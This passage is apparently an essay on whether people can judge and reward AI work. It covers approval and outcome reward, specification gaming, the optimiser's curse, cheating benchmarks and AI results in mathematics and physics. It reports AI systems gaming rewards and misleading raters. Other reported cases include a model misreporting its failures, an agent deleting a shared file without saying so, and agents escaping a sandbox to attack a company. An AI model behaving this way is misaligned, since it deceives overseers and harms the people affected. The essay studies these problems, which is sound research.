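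That paper's remedy is to accept an answer only when it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it passes a false claim. If each check passes at most a fifth of false claims and the errors are independent, five checks together pass at most 1 in 3,125 false claims. But independence is hard to justify when one agent chooses the claims, because that agent may have learned what all five checks overlook.

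The simplest way criticism helps people is by directing their attention. In 2022 experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than the human reviewers they had hired, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and were misled by fewer false ones.

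Help with judging answers can also make people too trusting. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers from a system they knew was usually, but not always, right. The simple forms of assistance tested gave no overall advantage. In one study, people who researched a question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence for Wentworth's concern. They trained models to earn approval, then asked people to judge the results within a few minutes. The models became better at convincing people without becoming better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming. The researchers hadn't asked the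 models to deceive anyone. Christiano had conceded that fooling people is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. He expected good work to become easier than fooling people in long evaluations with well-informed critics, which this experiment didn't test.

AI judges have a different weakness when the work resembles their own. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six leading models did on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models met, on any task, the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. They also preferred their own output to better human work. If recognising good work were always much easier than producing it, a model that couldn't write a report of that standard should still have been able to recognise one.

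More capable models may still favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater ability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse. Models can misjudge their work in other ways too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises an earlier round of Epoch's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed those models so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

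Epoch's staff could see this mistake, but they already knew how to run such experiments. Their grading is good evidence that experts can judge work at or below their own level, though it can't show how well they would judge a plan far beyond it.

### Learning to see it afterwards

Chess and Go offer better evidence on that point, because programs have played far above human level for years and people have had time to study them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters ideas that AlphaZero had developed on its own.

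AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that were stronger along the lines of play AlphaZero preferred than along inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if positions chosen to illustrate it could improve the play of a weaker version of the program, and if human games didn't already account for it well. Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these patterns unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles illustrating the same ideas.

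All four did better on the new positions, but by very different amounts. Nobody explained AlphaZero's ideas to them in words, so they had to work them out from the moves. There were only four people and no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers had also discarded patterns that the weaker program couldn't learn. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some superhuman ideas, but not how many.

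Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues studied a much larger group in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They compared more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have played. The players' moves improved markedly after such programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and the new moves were more likely to be good. Moves that differed from the program's choice improved as well, so the players hadn't just memorised its openings.

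In both studies, people already knew that the program won, so they had good reason to keep studying a move that looked wrong. A supervisor doesn't have that reason when an untested agent submits an odd drawing, because approval reward requires the supervisor to recognise a good plan before its results are measured.

A supervisor could still take advantage of this order by letting an agent design small trusses, loading hundreds of them until they break, and studying the ones that do unexpectedly well. This would better prepare the supervisor to judge a drawing of a full-sized bridge that nobody can afford to test to destruction. It works only as far as the lessons from small trusses apply to large ones. Some may not, because slender bars, for example, buckle under compression more easily as they get longer.

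### How far judging outruns inventing

Preparation of this kind is central to Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei, an AI researcher, observes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good tests do much the same for a program. His *verifier's law* holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions:

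- Everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution.
- Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality.
- The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. "Easy to verify" has to mean more than quick to check. A lock checks a 20-letter password instantly, but there are about 10²⁸ possible passwords and a wrong guess gives no hint about the next. Wei says one can average many pass-or-fail results to get a continuous score, but that doesn't help if every attempt fails. His five conditions for easy verification also fit measurement better than human recognition. A simulated load test can meet all five, while a person studying drawings is slow and can look at only one at a time.

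Wei's examples and those from the earlier disputes fall into four broad groups.

| Judging compared with inventing | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Much easier | A finished Sudoku; a selection of numbers with the right total; a security hole that someone has pointed out; a proof in a form that software can check | The solution contains everything the checker needs |
| Easier after preparation | A program with thorough tests; a competition problem with an answer key; a truss, for someone who understands triangles | Someone does the preparation once and reuses it |
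| About equally hard | The sum of two 900-digit numbers; another person's data-processing program | Checking means redoing most of the work |
| Harder | Every fact in an essay; the benefits of a new diet; the absence of security holes or hidden messages | The checker has to rule out many faults or wait years for a result |

It is less clear whether research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that academic research is, including AI alignment research. He accepts that some tasks are easier to do than to check. For instance, encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

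Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed about encryption in a 2022 discussion. Christiano thought it obvious that recognising a good cipher is easier than generating one. Dai replied that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good one, mostly by discovering how ciphers fail. He added that even after that work, nobody could prove AES was secure.

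Whether it is easier to recognise a good plan than to devise one depends on whether one counts the preparation. Someone who had to spend years learning to judge a single cipher might as well have learned to design it. For a supervisor who will rate thousands of proposals of the same kind, the preparation soon adds little work per proposal. Approval reward is therefore better suited to established fields such as bridge design, where engineers have already learned from many collapses, than to a really new kind of device, which no one has yet seen fail.

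A task can also move down the table during training. To check a truss drawing from an honest colleague, the supervisor mostly needs to understand why the truss should hold. If the drawing comes from an agent that has learned which weaknesses the supervisor overlooks, the supervisor must also rule out every hidden fault, as with secure software. Good critics can move the task back up by pointing to particular joints, provided they know more than the supervisor and the supervisor checks what they say. Byrnes's auditor, looking for one useful proposal in a million, would need critics that almost never missed a bad proposal.

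## Can a supervisor tell a brilliant strategy from an exploited reward?

With outcome reward, the supervisor doesn't have to judge drawings but still has to decide whether a high score reflects a good design. Suppose the agent submits a web of hair-thin bars that weighs one gram, and the simulator reports that the web holds the load. Under the 1/*m* reward, this design earns 1,000, which is 40,000 times as much as the 40 kg truss. It could be the best structure anyone has ever designed, but more likely the simulator's programmers forgot to account for buckling in thin bars.

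In *Specification gaming*, their name for reward hacking, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place surprising solutions on a spectrum, with AlphaGo's Move 37 at the desirable end. At the other end is a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to flip the block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the difference to how correctly the designers specified the task. They accept that nobody has an objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

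### One search, two kinds of surprise

The same training run can produce both a discovery and an exploit. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, hiders learned to lock the ramps, and seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Dharna and colleagues explain that the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders also exploited a flaw, learning to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent them through the wall. Removing a ramp protects the hiders just as well as locking it, so the reward did not favor the tactic the designers liked.

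Some results are hard to classify as a brilliant strategy or an exploited reward even after someone has explained them. Batra and colleagues wanted a simulated humanoid to find many different ways of walking, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no robot could get anywhere with both values near zero. Simulations like this usually end when the robot's torso drops too low, but the researchers removed that rule to see what would happen. The robot fell over and slid along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. You can't tell whether this is a discovery or a failure by studying the robot, because the answer depends on whether the designers wanted varied ways of moving or, say, a robot that could climb stairs.

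Better training methods can make exploits more common. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good method may find an intricate loophole where a poorer one would have produced a solution closer to what the designers intended. The designers' mistake is often an assumption they didn't know they had made. For example, the designers of a traffic management system might assume that the routing software it depends on has no bugs.

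### What the highest score is worth

Even with a fair test and no cheating, the highest-scoring design will usually turn out worse than its score suggests. Picking the top score favours both good designs and designs that scored too high by chance. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*.

Suppose each design has a true value *V*, measured from the average design, and the test reports *X* = *V* + *E*, where the error *E* is independent of *V*. If both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions centred on zero, the expected true value of a design with score *x* is

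E[*V* | *X* = *x*] = *x* · σ²_V / (σ²_V + σ²_E),

where σ²_V and σ²_E are the variances, which measure how widely the true values and the errors spread. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so the supervisor should expect half of the chosen design's apparent advantage to be real. The table gives the expected results when both variances are 1.

| Designs tested | Highest score | True value of the design with that score | True value of the best design |
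|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Each time, the supervisor gets a design half as good as its score suggested, but still gets about 71% of what a perfect test would have found. Testing more designs also keeps helping. If errors always behaved like this, the supervisor could correct for them by halving every score.

Errors don't always behave like this, because one bug in a simulator can add far more to a score than ordinary noise can. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*², for any *t* above 1. Among a million designs, the largest error will be around 1,000, while the best true value is still about 5. The design with the highest score will almost certainly be the one with the largest error, and its expected true value is about 0.003. The supervisor would do nearly as well by picking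 a design at random.

The results differ because large errors become rare at different rates. With normal errors, a score of 6 is about 8,100 times as likely to come from a true value of 3 and an error of 3 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 6. With the second kind of error, a score of 1,000 might come from a true value of 5 and an error of 995, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 1,000. Those two errors are almost equally likely, but designs with a true value of 5 are extremely rare, so the design is probably ordinary. A higher score is then a bad sign, because the expected true value falls from about 0.3 at a score of 10 to 0.03 at a score of 100.

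The opposite happens if true values have the heavy tail and the errors are normally distributed. An enormous score is then almost entirely real, because errors that large are extremely unlikely. So a supervisor needs some idea of whether enormous discoveries or enormous scoring errors are more likely in their field. Scoring in Go has no errors, so AlphaGo Zero's designers could trust its 100 wins in 100 games.

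The calculation also assumes that the test is equally reliable for every design, but engineers will have checked a simulator against many beams and perhaps no webs of hair-thin bars. If the simulator's errors for beams have a third of the spread of the true values, 90% of a beam's apparent advantage is real. If its errors for strange designs have three times the spread of the true values, only 10% of a strange design's apparent advantage is real. So a sensible supervisor would discount a strange design heavily even when it scores as well as a beam, and would sometimes reject a truss as a result.

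### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) shows how hard it is to rule out exploits by finding a good enough *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the supervisor wants. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They prove that when an agent can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and useless ones that give every policy the same score.

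This is a much stricter standard than ranking designs correctly. Suppose three designs have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and a proxy scores them 0, 1 and 10. An agent that always submits the middle design averages 1 on both measures. An agent that submits the best design 20% of the time and the worst 80% of the time averages 2 on the proxy but only 0.4 in true value. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score but lowers the true value, even though the proxy ranks the designs correctly.

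If each agent had to pick one design and stick to it, the same proxy would be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that imperfect proxies can be unhackable when the agent can choose from only a finite set of policies. This result is of little help with neural networks, whose settings developers adjust almost continuously.

The theorem proves only that a harmful switch exists, not that an agent will make it. In this example, an agent that fully maximised the proxy would always submit the third design, which really is the best. But the theorem does mean that a rising score can't guarantee improvement unless the supervisor has already written down what they want, up to a change of units.

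### How designers found out

Researchers have long known that agents exploit their scores. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The designers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but the agent instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. Someone who saw only the score would have concluded that the agent was superhuman at racing.

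Dharna and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of many later cases. Jakob Foerster and others were training teams of agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II, and they believed training was going as planned because the rewards were rising. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents were just running outside the area in which they had control. The game's built-in program then took over their armies and won the battles.

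Klissarov and colleagues had a similar surprise with NetHack, a dungeon game in which their agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent succeeded 40% of the time on a task on which many earlier methods had failed. When the researchers studied its games, they found that it never left the first level. It hunted for and ate a yellow mould, which made its character hallucinate, so every monster's appearance kept changing. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the game's checking program counted that as success. Earlier agents hadn't found this trick, perhaps because they explored less well, which fits Krakovna and colleagues' warning about better training methods.

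A supervisor can't catch an exploit by watching if it has no obvious signs. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second, deliberately leaving out the capacitors that engineers would normally use. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope, which plots a signal over time, showed its frequency jumping about. The circuit had become a radio, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. It passed the test because the test sampled only two milliseconds at a time, and the radio signals were steady enough over that period.

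Other exploits are exposed when the agent has to use what it appears to have achieved. OpenAI's Minecraft agent found a glitch that made an item it hadn't crafted appear in its inventory. It got the reward for a crafting table but had no working table, so it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe. A second agent, whose initial training had focused on the opening minutes of human games, learned to craft properly and made better tools. Once an agent can reach the rewards for those tools often enough, the glitch brings less reward than real crafting, because a fake table can't be used to make them.

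People understood all these tricks quickly once they had looked in the right place, because they knew what a boat race or a steady signal on an oscilloscope should look like. A supervisor judging a new kind of device has a much vaguer idea of what normal operation looks like. A collection of known exploits also can't include the ones nobody noticed, so it probably makes detection look easier than it is.

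A person who judges success by eye can also be fooled. In a 2017 experiment, people watched short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### How often current agents cheat

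Language models know a great deal about what people want, which might lead them to avoid obvious cheating, and some now do. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the same tests, including those for Claude and Grok.

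| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%.

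Whether an agent cheats depends on its circumstances as well as the model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

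Even if an agent rarely cheats, most of its startling scores can come from cheating when real breakthroughs are rarer still. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of its runs produces a breakthrough, and all breakthroughs and cheats earn startling scores. If the agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's tests, eight out of nine startling scores will come from cheating. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, 628 out of 629 would.

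These measurements also depend on someone recognising the cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, used software to search records of agents' work for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case that NIST reported. The agency warns that the software may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program, rather than a human or AI judge, can detect when an agent uses one. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent might still find one that nobody planted.

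Outsiders sometimes find out before the supervisor does. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped an environment meant to keep them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

### What the remedies do to new strategies

Designers can easily prevent exploits by preventing surprises. After the boat race, OpenAI suggested having agents learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the course. This would probably have prevented the exploit, but an agent that sticks to what people do also won't find good unexpected strategies like the truss. Designers therefore have to judge a remedy by how many good strategies it loses as well as how many bad ones it stops.

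**Held-out tests** reject very few brilliant strategies. The supervisor checks the winning design with a test that wasn't used in training. They could run the one-gram web through a second simulator written by other people, or build a small version of the web. A truss passes such a test as easily as a beam does, and the supervisor doesn't need to know why it works.

A second simulator helps most when errors are rare but huge. Suppose 1 design in 10,000 exploits a bug that puts it above every legitimate design. A million designs will include about 100 of these, and they will rank at the top. If the second simulator has an unrelated bug that also affects 1 design in 10,000, the chance that any of those 100 exploits both bugs is only about 1%. The supervisor can reject them and find the best legitimate design just below.

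The second test has to fail in different ways from the first. If neither simulator models buckling, the web will pass both. The supervisor also has to run the second test early enough, because training makes whatever earns reward more common. After enough training on the faulty simulator, every design on the list may exploit the bug. The supervisor could add the second test to the reward, but then the agent would learn to pass that test too, and the supervisor would need a third test to check its designs.

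**Replication**, or repeating the result, helps only if something about the test changes. Repeating an identical test removes errors due to luck, but not errors built into the scoring. The boat will circle the lagoon on every run, and a flipped Lego block will get the same reward every time. Bird and Layzell's radio would have failed in a building with no computers nearby, so a second laboratory might have exposed it without anyone suspecting a radio. Testing under changed conditions requires no understanding of the strategy, and it rejects few novel strategies other than those that depend on local conditions.

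Vaid's results suggest that when several agents can see each other's work, their agreement on an odd solution is weak evidence that it is legitimate. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agreement means little unless the agents work separately, and even then they may all have found the same bug.

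**Asking for an explanation** does require the supervisor to understand the strategy, at least in part. If they reject whatever they can't follow, they lose every good strategy whose explanation is too long or too technical for them. They can keep more of these strategies by using the explanation to decide what to measure. If the explanation is that a truss needs its diagonals to stop it folding, a supervisor who can't follow the geometry can remove a diagonal, load the truss and see whether it folds. An explanation of the one-gram web would presumably have to mention how it resists buckling, so the supervisor would know to test that next.

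Explanations can mislead a judge who relies on them instead of checking the work. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model started adding comments saying that its simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and the second model repeated this in its labels. The researchers fixed the problem by showing the second model only the code.

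**Penalising detected exploits** requires less of the supervisor, who has to recognise the trick but not the merits of a good strategy. But detectors make mistakes, and training a model against one can teach it to cheat in ways the detector misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tried an alternative called GRAFT in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a detector flags an attempt, they confine what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models with simple detectors, this could also prevent exploits that the detectors had missed, and the models still learned the intended task.

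This ability to generalise could hinder invention. If a detector wrongly flagged a truss as an exploit because the truss was unusually light, GRAFT would remove what the model had learned about trusses, and perhaps about other light structures the detector hadn't flagged. A penalty would have a similar effect on the flagged designs. Hu and colleagues didn't test for this because their tasks had a known right way to do them.

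**Limiting how hard the agent pursues the score** doesn't require the supervisor to understand the designs, but it sacrifices more novelty than any other remedy. Instead of taking the design with the highest score, the supervisor could choose at random from the top 1%. Among the million designs with 100 that exploit a bug, this reduces the chance of choosing an exploit from near certainty to 1%. With normally distributed errors for the rest, the expected true value falls from 3.44 to about 1.88. The greater loss is that the method also avoids rare inventions, because it can't distinguish them from rare exploits. If only one of the million designs is a truss, the supervisor has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it.

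A penalty for moving away from the starting policy has the same drawback, and it may not stop the exploit. Under the optimal policy given earlier, with β = 0.05, a reward of 0.025 multiplies a truss's probability weight by about 1.6, while a reward of 1,000 multiplies the one-gram web's by e²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which would overcome almost any starting probability. MONA's exclusion of later rewards doesn't help, because the web's reward comes in a single step.

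Capping the reward deals with enormous errors more directly. If no design can earn more than 0.05, the reward for a 20 kg structure, the web's weight increases by a factor of only about 2.7, so a rare exploit stays rare. To choose the cap, the supervisor has to foresee roughly how light a structure could be, though not what it would look like. If they set the cap too low, the agent will have no reason to prefer a genuine 10 kg structure to a 20 kg one.

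## Do successes in games and mathematics carry over to devices and research?

Rechecking a suspicious design takes little time or effort in a simulator, but a great deal with a real bridge. In its first three days of training, AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second, each with an exact result. A full test of a coating meant to prevent rust for fifty years may take decades.

If a project lasts for a time *T* and each result takes a time *d* to arrive, an agent can learn from at most *T*/*d* rounds of results. It can run many trials in each round, but trials in the same round can't build on one another. A budget *B* also limits the agent to *B*/*c* trials if each costs *c*. In the earlier example of a design with ten decisions, a halfway reward cut the number of tries to about 200,000. Those tries would cost $200 at a tenth of a cent per simulated load test, but $200 million at $1,000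 per physical model.

Random variation in the score further increases the number of runs needed. Suppose the scores from repeated runs of a method have a standard deviation of σ. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of size δ, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an experimenter needs about 16(σ/δ)² runs of the old method and as many of the new one. Detecting an improvement as large as σ takes about 16 runs of each method, and detecting an improvement half that size takes about 64.

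### Exact scores and cheap trials

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is a convenient problem because a computer can check any proposed method exactly. The school method uses eight multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. Larger matrices can be cut into quarters and his method repeated on the pieces, so doubling the size multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. The work for *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7, or about *n*^2.81, instead of *n*³.

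In 2022, Alhussein Fawzi, Matej Balog and colleagues at DeepMind turned the search for such methods into a game for one player. Their agent, AlphaTensor, starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the whole calculation. Each move subtracts a simpler table that stands for a single multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. The reward is −1 per move, so a method with fewer multiplications scores higher. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's trick applied twice.

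AlphaTensor closely resembles AlphaGo Zero, with a network trained by reward and a lookahead that uses the network. The designers also tried rewarding speed on a particular chip, and the agent found methods that ran 10–20% faster on that chip than the usual ones, without being told how the chip worked. Within a week, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer had built on AlphaTensor's results, cutting one of its methods for 5-by-5 matrices from 96 multiplications to 95.

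AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses its score to select programs, not to train its language model. The model suggests changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and good versions go into later prompts. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about three quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time. These discoveries came from search at the time of use, starting from a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing.

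Some newer systems do both at once. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a method from January 2026 that keeps training a language model while it works on a single problem. It produced a program for graphics processors that ran over 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The essay contrasts this with Muon, a training method that people invented in 2024 while competing to train a small language model quickly. Muon cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes through original research. A system optimizing for an exact score can therefore set a record without a new idea, and the size of the improvement doesn't show whether there was one.

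All these searches benefit from a graded score. A method that uses 50 multiplications scores better than one that uses 60, so the search can improve step by step. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* points out that a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal until an attempt passes.

### Proofs, where the verdict comes last

A proof is a harder case because a nearly correct proof fails just as a hopeless one does. The most famous example so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could speed up without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, a system built by OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirmed the argument.

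OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search that people steered throughout. The researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents over from other problems and showed them the Euler solution. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, used a coding tool to gather the most useful insights, and passed these on.

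The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had worked throughout, the total would be about 100 years of agent time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

The agents found the proof without help from Lean. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the finished argument into a form that Lean could check exactly, which made the result trustworthy. During the search, the agents must have had another way to tell promising ideas from bad ones, presumably their own judgement of one another's arguments, along with the researchers' choice of stepping stones.

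It is hard to say how much of that ability came from reward, because OpenAI published an account of the search but did not disclose what it had rewarded in training the model. It may have rewarded correct proofs, answers to different kinds of problems, raters' approval or some mixture. Training was also still in progress, and OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through the search. The result shows that a trained system can solve a problem that people had failed to solve for decades, but it doesn't show which kind of reward is needed.

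The agents also built on a human strategy. Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had developed a technique that layers infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combination blows up. By 2023 they had made it work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an outside force that was not smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's system and a rival team both relied heavily on this work and got past the remaining obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. An expert who knew their papers might therefore have foreseen the general approach, but not the particular whirlpool that completed it.

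The rival team was Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used several companies' models on related problems. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that the pair were using a specific method. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. OpenAI can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Terence Tao reported that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force.

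Decades of work had lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication from Strassen's 2.81 to just above 2.37, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it released a partly machine-checked proof that no method can do better. The proof contradicts a long-standing conjecture, described by Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, that the exponent could get as close to 2 as anyone liked. For *n* × *n* matrices with *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, *n*³ is a trillion steps, *n*^2.25 is a billion and *n*² is 100 million.

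AlphaTensor could not have produced the November result, however long it ran, because it searches for better methods, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Such a proof must cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. OpenAI credited the October method to an unnamed internal model, so outsiders can't trace this discovery to a particular training reward either.

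Even an exact check measures only correctness. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Buckmaster's experience supports their objection. He called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and apologised for one of the three papers they released.

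The objection matters less to someone who only needs a fast method for multiplying matrices, but it matters a good deal to mathematicians, who value a proof partly for what they can do with its ideas afterwards. They could reward clarity as well as correctness, but somebody would have to judge the clarity, so the limits of approval reward would apply again. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean can't check that.

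### Devices that a simulator can score

The physicist Mario Krenn's work is closer to the truss problem, because his programs design experiments that people can build. In 2016, he and his colleagues introduced Melvin, a program that combined optical parts such as mirrors, beam splitters and holograms at random. It calculated how each arrangement would affect light and checked whether the result had the properties the physicists wanted. It simplified successful designs and saved useful ones as parts for new designs, much as Go-Explore later kept an archive of places to return to.

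The physicists were looking for unusual forms of *entanglement*, a link between particles that makes their measurements agree in ways classical physics can't explain. In 2018, Manuel Erhard and colleagues reported an experiment, based on one of Melvin's designs, that entangled three photons in a more complicated way than anyone had managed before. Dharna and colleagues note that people at first dismissed some designs of this kind as impossible.

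Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that laboratories have since built many experiments that Krenn's programs designed. Physicists could measure whether a design worked long before they could explain it, and they usually needed weeks to understand the physics. In 2017, the effort to understand one design led to a new way of entangling photons.

Krenn wanted to shorten this step, and took his test of understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand something when they can see what will follow from it without doing the exact calculation. Krenn and his colleagues therefore built Theseus, a program that draws each experiment as a network of points and lines. It adjusts the strengths of the lines until the calculated light matches the target, then removes as many lines as it can without spoiling the result. People can usually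 understand the remaining network immediately. In one case, researchers saw why a design worked and extended it by hand to a more complicated kind of entanglement.

This is encouraging for a supervisor who wants to use approval reward. A physical idea that takes weeks to recognise in one form may take only moments in another, so a program that simplifies designs can let the supervisor approve a wider range of plans.

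Gravitational-wave detectors, a more ambitious case, measure tiny amounts of stretching in space with laser beams that travel along arms kilometres long. In 2025, Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari started from a large adjustable layout of lasers and mirrors, and had a program tune it for the best calculated sensitivity under realistic limits on the equipment. Some of the designs beat the best human plans in simulation, and could in principle survey up to 50 times as much of the universe. Nobody can build dozens of such detectors to compare them, so the physicists have to trust the simulator. That trust is reasonable because the theory of light and mirrors is unusually exact.

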